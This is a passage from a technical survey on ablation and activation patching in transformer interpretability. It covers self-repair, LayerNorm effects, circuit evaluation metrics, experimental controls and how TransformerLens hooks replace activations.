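where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This shortcut, direct logit attribution, can be far off. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared it with the exact calculation, which subtracts the head's output from the final stream and recomputes the LayerNorm. For the heads of GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average direct effect.

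### Freezing and path patching

A researcher can measure a direct effect by storing every component's output during a normal run, then ablating A in a second run while overwriting every later component's output with its stored value. Overwriting only some of these outputs shows how much of the total effect depends on how those components respond to the ablation.

Path patching isolates a single route. To measure how much of A's effect passes through a later head B:

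1. Run the model normally and store every output.
2. Ablate A, freeze every other component except B, and record what B writes.
3. Run the model again with A intact, replace B's write with the recorded one, and let everything after B respond.

In step 2, the stream that B reads differs from normal only by d. In step 3, the output changes only because B's write has changed. We can repeat this for every B, but the separate effects won't generally sum to the indirect effect, because the later layers are nonlinear.

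### The Hydra effect

In the one-number model, block 1 offset a third of the ablation's direct effect. Trained transformers do something similar, which researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues noticed it in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. After they ablated the heads that copy the right name, other heads copied it instead. They suspected that training with dropout had produced these backup heads.

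McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, for example about which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt and each layer, they replaced the layer's output at the final position with outputs from 15 other prompts in turn. They compared every later layer's direct effect on the top token's logit before and after the ablation.

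For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect because later layers compensated in two ways. Some attention layers contributed more to the top token's logit. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 raised that logit by much more than usual. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation.

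At middle depths, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers did most of the compensating after ablations at earlier layers, but by layer 23 of 32, MLP layers did almost all of it. At that layer, a linear fit between the ablated layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so the damage came from how later layers used the altered stream.

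The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. But the experiment covers only one model and one kind of prompt, and removing a whole attention layer is a drastic change.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text from the Pile, the dataset behind the Pythia models. They tested seven models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and measured

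```
self-repair = (change in the right token's logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)
```

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Each head matters on few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

Self-repair appeared in the later layers of all seven models. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the ablated head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. Ablating early heads tended to cause further damage instead.

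Part of the repair came from the final LayerNorm. If S and S′ are its divisors before and after the ablation and no other component responds, the right token's logit changes by

```
Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE
```

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect was 0.5, and removing the head makes the divisor 2% smaller. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's direct effect.

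The LayerNorm divisor usually shrinks after ablation. For one head in the last block of Pythia-160M, the original divisor S was larger than the post-ablation divisor S′ on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head in that block, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been contributing positively to it. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each block, so the last block's MLP doesn't read the head's output, and only the final LayerNorm can explain the increase.

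Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They use only the selected tokens and limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Without these two steps, some averages reach thousands of per cent. They treat the 30% as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise share. Their discussion at one point calls the figure a share of self-repair, but it is a share of the direct effect.

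Another part of the repair came from a few MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to that output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most important such neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The responsible neurons vary with the text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was largest.

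Ablation causes damage that never occurs in normal use, yet a model may still repair it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this repair is a by-product of how transformers build predictions. In their account, when several heads can supply a missing name, an early one normally does so and the others aren't needed. If that head is ablated, the signal that a name is missing remains in the residual stream, and a later head responds to it. In GPT-2 Medium, adding one head's output to its own input made the head write less in the same direction, as this account predicts. However, induction heads don't seem to be replaced in this way.

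### Repair as ordinary opposition

When the head is removed, the neuron that subtracts 0.7 still computes the same function, but on a smaller input. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that most self-repair works like this. An ablation compares only two points, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to its input.

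They therefore varied the size of the change. Four chat models judged statements true or false, and in each model one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. Each statement had a partner with the opposite answer. Ahmad and colleagues set the neurons' activation on a scale λ, where +1 is the normal value, −1 is the partner's value and 0 is halfway between them. They then measured how much various later neurons and directions, r, contributed to the right verdict:

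```
E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ
```

If γ_r is negative, r opposes the main neurons in the normal run and opposes the verdict less as their signal fades. Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of the range, whereas a component that switched on at a threshold would have produced a bend.

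The scale also shows how far from normal an ablation can take a model. A value v corresponds to λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m is the midpoint of the pair and Δ is the partner's value minus the normal one. For the earlier neuron that outputs 10.2 for singular subjects and 9.8 for plural ones, mean ablation gives λ = 0. Zero ablation gives λ = −50 on singular sentences and +50 on plural ones, far outside the range from −1 to +1 where Ahmad and colleagues tested the straight line.

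Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation to LayerNorm, while Rushing and Nanda's figure is 30%. Both could be right, because the two studies measure different things, and because removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, whereas swapping in a partner's value need not. The evidence for a linear relationship is strong on this task, but Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, all with negative slopes.

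Layers also oppose one another without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers write. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the cosine similarity averaged about −0.2, so each layer partly reverses the one before. To test whether the effect was causal, they scaled a layer's contribution to the next layer's input by factors from 0 to 2. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion to the factor. When they removed the contribution entirely, some layers, mostly early ones, wrote part of the missing vector themselves.

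Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern of opposition between neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models, and they didn't test Pythia. GPT-2 does repair itself, so this opposition can't fully explain self-repair.

### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split self-repair into parts that add up exactly. On the Mary-and-John task, they zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name. The deficit D is the direct effect those heads had on the logit difference, and the harm H is how far the logit difference actually fell:

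```
D − H = R + B + N
```

R comes from copy-suppression heads. These heads normally lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict, but they lower it less when the retrieval signal weakens. B is the net change in the direct effects of all other heads and MLP layers, and N comes from the final LayerNorm. Zeroing ten heads in GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, with 0.32 from copy suppression (R), 0.51 from other components (B) and 0.14 from LayerNorm (N).

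They then compared six Pythia models at similar deficits on 2,000 new prompts. In two further conditions, they froze the heads that had responded most at their normal outputs, first without and then with the copy-suppression heads:

| Pythia model | Deficit | Harm | Harm, backup heads frozen | Harm, copy-suppression heads frozen too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
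| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models did slightly better after the ablation than before it, while in the three larger ones more than half of the deficit remained. The change occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters rather than gradually with size. Copy suppression explains part of the change. The heads that perform it normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model, so there was less suppression to release in the larger model.

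Freezing the backup heads in the 12B model raised the harm by 0.30 logits, so these heads still protect the output. The attention heads' direct effects had risen by only 0.07 in total, but Gupta and colleagues suggest that responses in opposite directions partly cancel in that total. Freezing a head also changes what later layers read, which direct effects don't measure.

They also tested what the backup heads respond to, using a version of path patching to remove the retrieval heads' output from only the backup heads' input. The backup heads' contribution then stayed about the same or fell slightly, whereas it rose after the full ablation. The rise must therefore depend on other components first changing their output, not just on the vector missing from the backup heads' own input.

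### Deleting whole layers

Self-repair is one reason a transformer can lose an entire layer and still work. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and tested them on a million tokens from the Pile. They also swapped neighbouring layers. The models typically kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining.

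In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. After a swap, the originally later layer reads a stream that lacks the earlier layer's write, and the earlier layer reads a stream that already includes the later layer's write, yet both writes are still useful. This suggests that many middle layers depend little on their immediate neighbours. That may not hold for families such as Llama 3, where Patrawala and colleagues found that each layer corrects the one before.

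Deleting the first layer made every model's output close to random guessing over many tokens. Lad and colleagues describe this layer as an extension of the embedding. In Pythia's parallel blocks, the first MLP reads only the current token's embedding, so it effectively gives each token a second, learned embedding that all later layers rely on. Swapping the last two layers also ruined Pythia's predictions, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same.

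GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia overall. Lad and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-2 was trained with dropout and its layers have fewer parameters, so deleting one removes less. They also report that models with more layers are more robust, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that larger Pythia models repair less. Both findings could hold if a large model loses a layer easily but repairs a given amount of damage poorly, since one layer is a smaller share of a deeper model and Gupta and colleagues matched the size of the damage.

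### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average, which makes the operation linear. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they converted one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned in between, for 300 steps in total in the smallest model and 800 in the largest. Validation loss on the fine-tuning dataset ended 0.01 to 0.07 higher than in models fine-tuned the same way with LayerNorm intact.

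In these models, removing one vector no longer changes how strongly a component reads the others. For GPT-2 small, the error of direct logit attribution fell from 49% to zero. Later attention and MLP layers can still change their outputs in response to an ablation, so its total and direct effects can differ.

Experiments on these models also confirm that some neurons act through LayerNorm. Three neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium affect all logits about equally, so they have little influence on which token ranks highest. But by increasing the norm of the residual stream, they can cause LayerNorm to shrink every logit, which lowers the model's confidence. Replacing their activations with the mean raised the loss in the original model and had no effect in the model without LayerNorm.

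The converted models are imperfect substitutes for the originals. They are overconfident, and GPT-2 XL fails so badly on a few sequences that its average loss on the Pile is 130, although the median is 1.09. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the small gap in loss. In the workshop version, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) accordingly claim only that LayerNorm isn't essential after training, whereas the earlier version concluded that it can't play a substantial role in language modelling.

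### Several residual streams

Some recent architectures keep more than one residual stream. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model with four. Before each layer, the model combines the four streams into one vector for the layer to read, then distributes the layer's output across all four. Learned matrices also mix the streams, so the skip path no longer carries a change in one stream forward unaltered.

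To find out whether the streams hold the same information, Peng and colleagues zeroed two of them at a given layer, restored one from a normal run, and measured how much of the damage disappeared:

```
recovery = 1 − KL(one restored) / KL(both zeroed)
```

The measure keeps the mixing matrices frozen at their normal values throughout, so it leaves out any change in the mixing that an ordinary ablation would include.

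| Streams zeroed | Recovery, first one restored | Recovery, second one restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Peng and colleagues interpret the high recovery figures for streams 0 and 2 as redundancy, since either stream can replace much of what the pair provided. But high recovery is weak evidence for redundancy, because for small changes, KL divergence grows with roughly the square of the change in the logits. If two streams each caused half of the same shift, restoring one would halve the shift and remove 75% of the divergence, even though neither stream duplicated the other.

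The differences within pairs are more informative because both figures in a pair share the same baseline. Restoring stream 1 always recovered less than restoring its partner, by 16 to 26 percentage points. Streams 1 and 3 hold similar representations by a standard similarity measure, so that measure alone would not have shown how much less the model relies on stream 1.

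## What an ablation result does and does not show

Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3.5 to 2. On these prompts, and with this replacement value, the output depends on what the head writes, but the head doesn't necessarily compute which name is correct. It may only pass on information that earlier layers computed, or supply an offset that later layers depend on. If the logit difference had not changed, the head might still contribute, because another component could be performing the same function.

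### Two components, ablated and restored

Let the right answer depend on two components, A and B. In an OR circuit either one is enough, and in an AND circuit the model needs both. Heimersheim and Nanda use these circuits to compare ablation, which they call noising, with the reverse experiment, denoising. Denoising starts from a run on a corrupted prompt, where neither component carries the right signal, and restores a component's value from the normal run. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds the ADDER, where each component contributes its own share. With equal shares, the results are:

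| Experiment | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A alone, or B alone | 0% lost | 100% lost | 50% lost |
| Ablate both | 100% lost | 100% lost | 100% lost |
| Restore A alone, or B alone | 100% recovered | 0% recovered | 50% recovered |
| Restore both | 100% recovered | 100% recovered | 100% recovered |

When we ablate one component at a time, both components look useless in the OR circuit, and each looks fully responsible in the AND circuit. The two effects in the AND circuit add up to 200%, so an ablation effect can't be read as a share of the credit. We can tell the circuits apart by also ablating both components together. The joint effect is larger than the sum of the single effects for OR, smaller for AND and equal for ADDER.

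*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared the effects of ablating heads separately and together, using eleven heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name on the Mary-and-John task. Some of these heads act as backups for others. The separate ablations lowered the logit margin by a total of 0.67, but ablating all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30, from a normal value of 2.57. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect roughly matched the sum of the separate effects, so the larger joint effect for the name-copying heads reflects redundancy among them.

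Restoring several components together can also have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one separately, which is the AND pattern. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts with a corrupted subject. Restoring five neighbouring layers at once gave a peak effect 1.75 times the sum of the five separate effects. The layers may compute something jointly, and restoring them together may also stop corrupted information from passing between them.

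Automated searches that ablate components one at a time and leave out those that seem not to matter can miss redundant components. In an OR circuit, such a search ablates A, sees no change and leaves A out. It then ablates B and the behaviour disappears, so it reports a circuit containing only B. If it had started with B, it would have reported only A. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes how a search by restoration, conversely, finds only half of an AND circuit. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes searching in both directions and combining the results.

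### Necessity and sufficiency

In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, ablation tests whether a component's normal value is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and restoration tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back. Neither property implies the other, since each component in the OR circuit is sufficient but not necessary, and each component in the AND circuit is necessary but not sufficient.

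A component that is sufficient to restore an answer may still depend on other components to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head and one neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron, in the next layer, turns the combination into the logit for "Prize". Restoring the neuron in a run on random words brings back the answer because the restored value comes from a normal run, in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Restoration finds a set of components that everything important passes through, while ablation finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings.

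*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes such cases using a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In overdetermination, both rocks hit at once and either one alone would have broken the bottle, so neither throw passes the test "without this, it wouldn't have happened". In pre-emption, Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's would have hit a moment later.

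Backup heads, which contribute more once the main head is gone, are cases of preemption. A researcher can find them by ablating the main head and then testing all the others again. Overdetermination has no main head to ablate first, so finding it may require searching over sets of components. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model, because several causes usually add up and each leaves a measurable effect. The eleven heads in GPT-2 small fit this description, since their individual effects were too small but not zero.

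Mueller also warns that causal dependence isn't always transitive. Ablating A can change B, and ablating B can change the output, while ablating A leaves the output unchanged. An earlier study of Pythia-70M found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item of a numbered list, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring the feature's own activation instead of the output logits, and found a chain of earlier features for single numbers in layer 0, lists of numbers in layer 1, and increasing sequences in layer 2. Anyone who measures only the output can therefore miss how an intermediate value is produced.

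### Measures that disagree

The choice of output measure can make a component appear or disappear. The log-probability of the right token is the loss with its sign reversed, so one row covers both:

| Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Logit difference | also improves when an edit merely damages the wrong token's logit |
| Log-probability, or loss | hardly moves when the right token is already near 100% |
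| Probability | depends on the starting point, and can't fall below zero |
| KL divergence | registers every change, whether harmful, helpful or irrelevant |
| Accuracy | registers nothing until the top answer changes |

Suppose we ablate a component that adds 2 to the correct token's logit and to no other. The logit difference falls by 2, whatever its starting value. The correct token's probability may fall from 76% to 30%, from 1.5% to 0.2% or from 99.3% to 95%, depending on the other logits. Its log-probability falls by about 0.9, 2.0 and 0.04 in these three cases, so the component's effect on log-probability would be easy to overlook on prompts where the correct token starts with a very high probability.

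Zhang and Nanda detected head 10 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small when they measured logit difference, but missed it when they measured probability. This head normally makes the right name less likely. They corrupted Mary-and-John prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, and then restored one head at a time to its normal output. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. In the corrupted runs, the original answer, "Mary", had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. This head's effect on probability was −0.022, which fell short of the −0.027 threshold.

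Measuring only accuracy can make heads whose contributions add up (an ADDER circuit) look like heads that are each sufficient alone (an OR circuit). *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studies models given a picture that conflicts with what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the learned answer, and ablating them as a group changed many predictions. For 85.5% of those examples, ablating any single head left the prediction unchanged. Single-head ablations still lowered the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so the heads made partial contributions that were too small to change the prediction alone.

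Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because it is nearly linear in what components write. But it can mislead in restoration experiments. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so an edit that only breaks the model and flattens its output will raise the logit difference towards zero. Checking the two logits separately reveals this. They recommend computing several measures, since a forward pass takes far more compute than any of them.

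### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose a head always adds 1 to the logit of whichever name came first. Ablating it lowers the logit difference by 1 on prompts where the correct name comes first and raises it by 1 on prompts where the correct name comes second. Over an even mixture of these prompts, the average effect is zero, the same as for a head that does nothing. Plotting the effect for each prompt, or splitting the prompts by template, would reveal the head's effect.

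The same cancellation can happen between components. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which examines a model's reliance on names as a shortcut, ablates all 448 heads one at a time and sums the positive and negative effects separately within each layer, so that a layer whose heads have opposing effects doesn't look inactive.

Percentages are also a problem because they depend on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and an ablated version has 3 and 1. Dividing the ablated average by the full average gives 2/2.25, or 89% of the original. Averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Prompts on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the average of percentages, because that difference is the denominator.

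### How robust are circuit scores?

To test a proposed circuit, researchers often ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues tested their Mary-and-John circuit this way and found that it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues varied the details of that test:

- Ablating edges, the connections between components, instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. When a researcher ablates only the heads outside the circuit, the heads inside it keep every connection to one another, including connections the circuit doesn't list.
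- Resampled values gave lower scores than means, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- Ablating at every token position, without sparing the positions the circuit specifies, gave lower scores.
- Computing the mean from more prompts gave higher scores.
- Prompts in which the repeated name comes first scored higher than prompts in which the right name does.

The version that best matches the published circuit ablates edges and distinguishes between token positions. Its median score was well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit's output favored the right name more strongly than the full model's did. This can happen when an ablation removes components that make the right answer less likely. Scores also varied widely across prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Miller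 and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts.

Miller and colleagues show that a circuit-search algorithm can score badly because it uses a different type of ablation from the one used to define the true circuit. They used tiny transformers compiled from known programs, one of which computes the proportion of x's so far in a string. One edge in that transformer carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same for every input of a given length, so resampling preserves them and the edge looks unnecessary. Zero ablation removes them, so the edge looks essential. Earlier researchers had defined the true circuit by zero ablation but scored search algorithms that used resampling. When Miller and colleagues defined the true circuit by resampling and had every algorithm test edges, all the algorithms recovered it perfectly.

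### The sports circuit in Pythia 2.8B

The largest change in their results concerns a circuit from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, using 1,500 players of baseball, basketball and American football. The team proposed that the first two layers combine the parts of the name, MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the athlete, and later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The team supported this mainly by simplifying the model step by step and measuring how often it still picked the right sport. For instance, replacing everything from layer 16 on with a simple linear readout lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%. Averaging out the attention layers from layer 2 on did little harm to the lookup.

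Miller and colleagues ablated every edge outside this circuit. When they replaced mean values with values from another athlete's prompt, accuracy fell to zero.

An accuracy of zero is worse than guessing, which would give 33%. The activations outside the circuit always came from an athlete who played a different sport, so they pushed the output toward a wrong answer, and the circuit had to outweigh them. Mean activations over all the athletes favour no particular sport, and a model ablated entirely with means scored about 33%. The result shows that the circuit can't outweigh the rest of the model, but the circuit may still retrieve the sport.

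Miller and colleagues add that the result doesn't refute the original work, which aimed to find where the model looks up the fact, not to list every component involved. When they ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance collapsed with both kinds of replacement. The circuit is therefore necessary in both cases, but whether it is sufficient depends on which replacement is used in the rest of the model.

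### Controls

Almost any large enough ablation does some damage, so an effect means little until we compare it with the effect of ablating something else, usually a random direction or a random set of components of the same size. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) made this comparison in a model that processes gene activity. It found that heads whose attention to pairs of genes matches known gene regulation mattered less to predictions than random heads. Ablating those heads had no significant effect, whereas ablating 20 random heads lowered the score slightly but significantly, from about 0.704 to 0.697.

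Random sets should also match the target's distribution over layers, because ablating early layers tends to do more harm. A matched set can't always avoid overlapping with the target, though. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B and destroyed 97.1% of the effect it was measuring. The group held more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so any control matched by layer had to include some of the same heads. That control shared 222 heads with the group and destroyed 90.5% of the effect. A control of the same size drawn only from the other heads destroyed 2.9%, but its heads were distributed differently over the layers. The overlap makes the first comparison understate how much the group differs from other heads, and the second comparison can't rule out that the layers explain the difference.

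Testing the same ablation on an unrelated task shows whether the damage is specific to the original task. Li and Subramani found three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that were in the circuits for all six of their tasks. One of them, head 10 in layer 4, is an attention sink, meaning that it mostly attends to a token that carries little information. Ablating it could lower the score on any of the six tasks, so a researcher who tested only one might wrongly conclude that the head's function is specific to that task.

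Testing on held-out prompts guards against selection bias. If we rank hundreds of heads by their effect on 80 prompts, some of the top few will be there by chance, and the same 80 prompts will overstate their effects. *Deneb-Vritra* ranks heads on one set of prompt templates and ablates progressively more of them on others. It plots the results for the highest-ranked heads alongside those for random heads and for the lowest-ranked heads, which work against the shortcut.

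A confidence interval should come from resampling prompts, with related prompts kept together. Aamir and Bin Adil had several replies to each trivia question, so they resampled whole questions 2,000 times. Replies to the same question resemble one another, and treating them as independent would have made the intervals too narrow. Aamir and Bin Adil also ablated the direction that had missed their AUROC threshold, as a negative control. If that had changed the model's behaviour too, the procedure itself would have been a likely cause.

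It helps to repeat the experiment with several replacement values, since an effect that appears only with zeros may come from the zeros themselves.

### A study with good controls

In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) combine most of these controls. They gave audio-language models recordings or transcripts of people describing a picture, and asked whether the speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. For each model and type of input, they picked the 0.5% of MLP neurons whose firing rates most favoured healthy speakers and the 0.5% whose firing rates most favoured impaired speakers. They then zeroed each set in turn. Ablating the "healthy" neurons should push answers towards "impaired", and vice versa.

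The neurons were chosen on one group of participants and tested on another. Each of the 24 neuron sets had to beat 20 random sets, matched for the number of neurons in each layer, on both average probability and log-odds after correction for multiple testing. Seven passed, all in the predicted direction. The four strongest shifted the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6, compared with at most 0.17 on average for random sets. In one model, ablating the selected neurons reversed 88% of the correct "healthy" answers, compared with 16% for random neurons.

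Zeroing a very active neuron has a larger effect than zeroing a less active one, so Zhao and colleagues also compared the eight strongest sets with neurons of similar activity. Six of the eight sets passed this test. Zeroing the four main sets did not change the models' judgements of the speaker's gender, and three of those four kept their specific effect on a second collection of recordings.

The ablations identified a small set of neurons with a large influence on the models' answers, but they did not locate the diagnostic information. Classifiers trained on these neurons identified impairment better than the models' own answers did. Classifiers trained on random neurons did about equally well, so the information was spread widely through the models.

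### States the model never produces

All of these experiments are open to the objection that an ablated state may be unlike any that occurred in training. Later layers then receive an unfamiliar input, and their output may reveal little about how the model normally works. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives this reason for preferring values from other prompts to zeros and means.

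Zhang and Nanda found signs that Gaussian noise disrupted the mechanism they were studying as well as removing information. On normal Mary-and-John prompts, the heads that copy the name gave the right name 0.58 of their attention. When the researchers swapped one name for the other, the pattern stayed the same with the roles reversed. When they added noise to the name instead, the heads split their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that guide them recovered the full logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise.

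Replacing activations with values from real prompts can still produce a state that the model doesn't naturally reach. Grant, Han and colleagues give a geometric reason in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc even though each coordinate comes from a natural state. They also measured such departures for several common intervention methods.

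Whether a departure matters depends on how later layers process it and on the claim being tested. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the behaviour, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that normal inputs never use. The objection is strongest against claims about the model's normal mechanism and weak when the aim is to prune a head, since the pruned model will run in the ablated state.

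To measure how often hidden pathways produce an intervention's result, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed later layers out of their usual range. Switching them off showed which interventions had produced the expected answer only because of them. The distance between the altered state and natural states did not help identify these cases. On a pronoun task, the misleading interventions tended to produce states closer to natural ones than the genuine interventions did.

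Liu and Chen found that a check further downstream worked better. They forced each later neuron back into the range it has in normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. Trained interventions that had to avoid the model's main directions were less reliable. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of their successes on subject–verb agreement failed the check in some settings.

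This is good evidence against the strongest form of the worry, but it has gaps. On planted pathways, the check caught 80–94% of the cases in which single neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of values was unusual. The standard interventions copied or shifted states to change the answer, and none inserted zeros, so the low rate is better evidence for patching between prompts than for zero ablation.

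## How TransformerLens hooks work

An ablation replaces a value that exists only while the model runs. According to TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*, reading the weights of an ordinary model in PyTorch, the framework behind most open language models, is fairly easy, but accessing the activations is much harder. The weights stay in memory as part of the model, whereas an activation is usually a temporary variable inside a function. Hooks make activations accessible.

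### What happens at a hook point

PyTorch builds a network out of modules, such as a linear layer or a whole transformer block. Each module has a forward function that turns its input into its output. A hook point is a module that returns its input unchanged, and TransformerLens has one at each activation that a user might want to reach. In simplified form:

```
class HookPoint(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
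        return x

q = hook_q(query_projection(x))
```

On its own, hook_q does nothing. But PyTorch lets users register a function on any module, called a forward hook, which runs as soon as the module's forward function has finished. With a function attached to hook_q, the last line runs like this:

1. The model computes the queries and passes them to hook_q, which returns them unchanged.
2. PyTorch triggers the forward hook, and TransformerLens calls the user's function with the queries.
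3. If the function returns a tensor, that tensor becomes the output of hook_q. If it returns None, the output stays as it was.
4. The model stores the output as q and carries on.

Everything computed from q now uses the new value, which is how a hook overrides one equation and leaves the others alone.

TransformerLens' *The Hook System* gives the signature as `hook_fn(tensor, *, hook)`. The second argument is the hook point itself, and it arrives by keyword, so the parameter must be called hook. A function with the parameters (x, h) raises an error. The hook point has a name, so one function can serve many places in the model:

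```
def replace_with_mean(x, hook):
    return means[hook.name].expand_as(x)
```

Here, `means` is a dictionary of averages from earlier runs. The returned tensor should have the same shape as the old one, which `expand_as` ensures. PyTorch doesn't check this, and a wrong shape won't always cause an error because many PyTorch operations stretch a smaller tensor to fit.

If a hook function needs more information, such as which head to ablate, Python's `functools.partial` can supply it. Defining the function inside a loop over heads is riskier because Python looks up the loop variable when the function runs, not when it is defined. A researcher who builds a list of twelve such functions before running the model will ablate the last head twelve times.

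### Returning a new tensor or editing the old one

A hook function can also write into the tensor it receives. These three function bodies look similar but do different things:

| Body of the hook function | Result |
|---|---|
| `return torch.zeros_like(x)` | later code receives a new tensor of zeros |
| `x[:] = 0` | the existing tensor now holds zeros, even though the function returns None |
| `x = torch.zeros_like(x)` | nothing changes, because the function never returns the new tensor |

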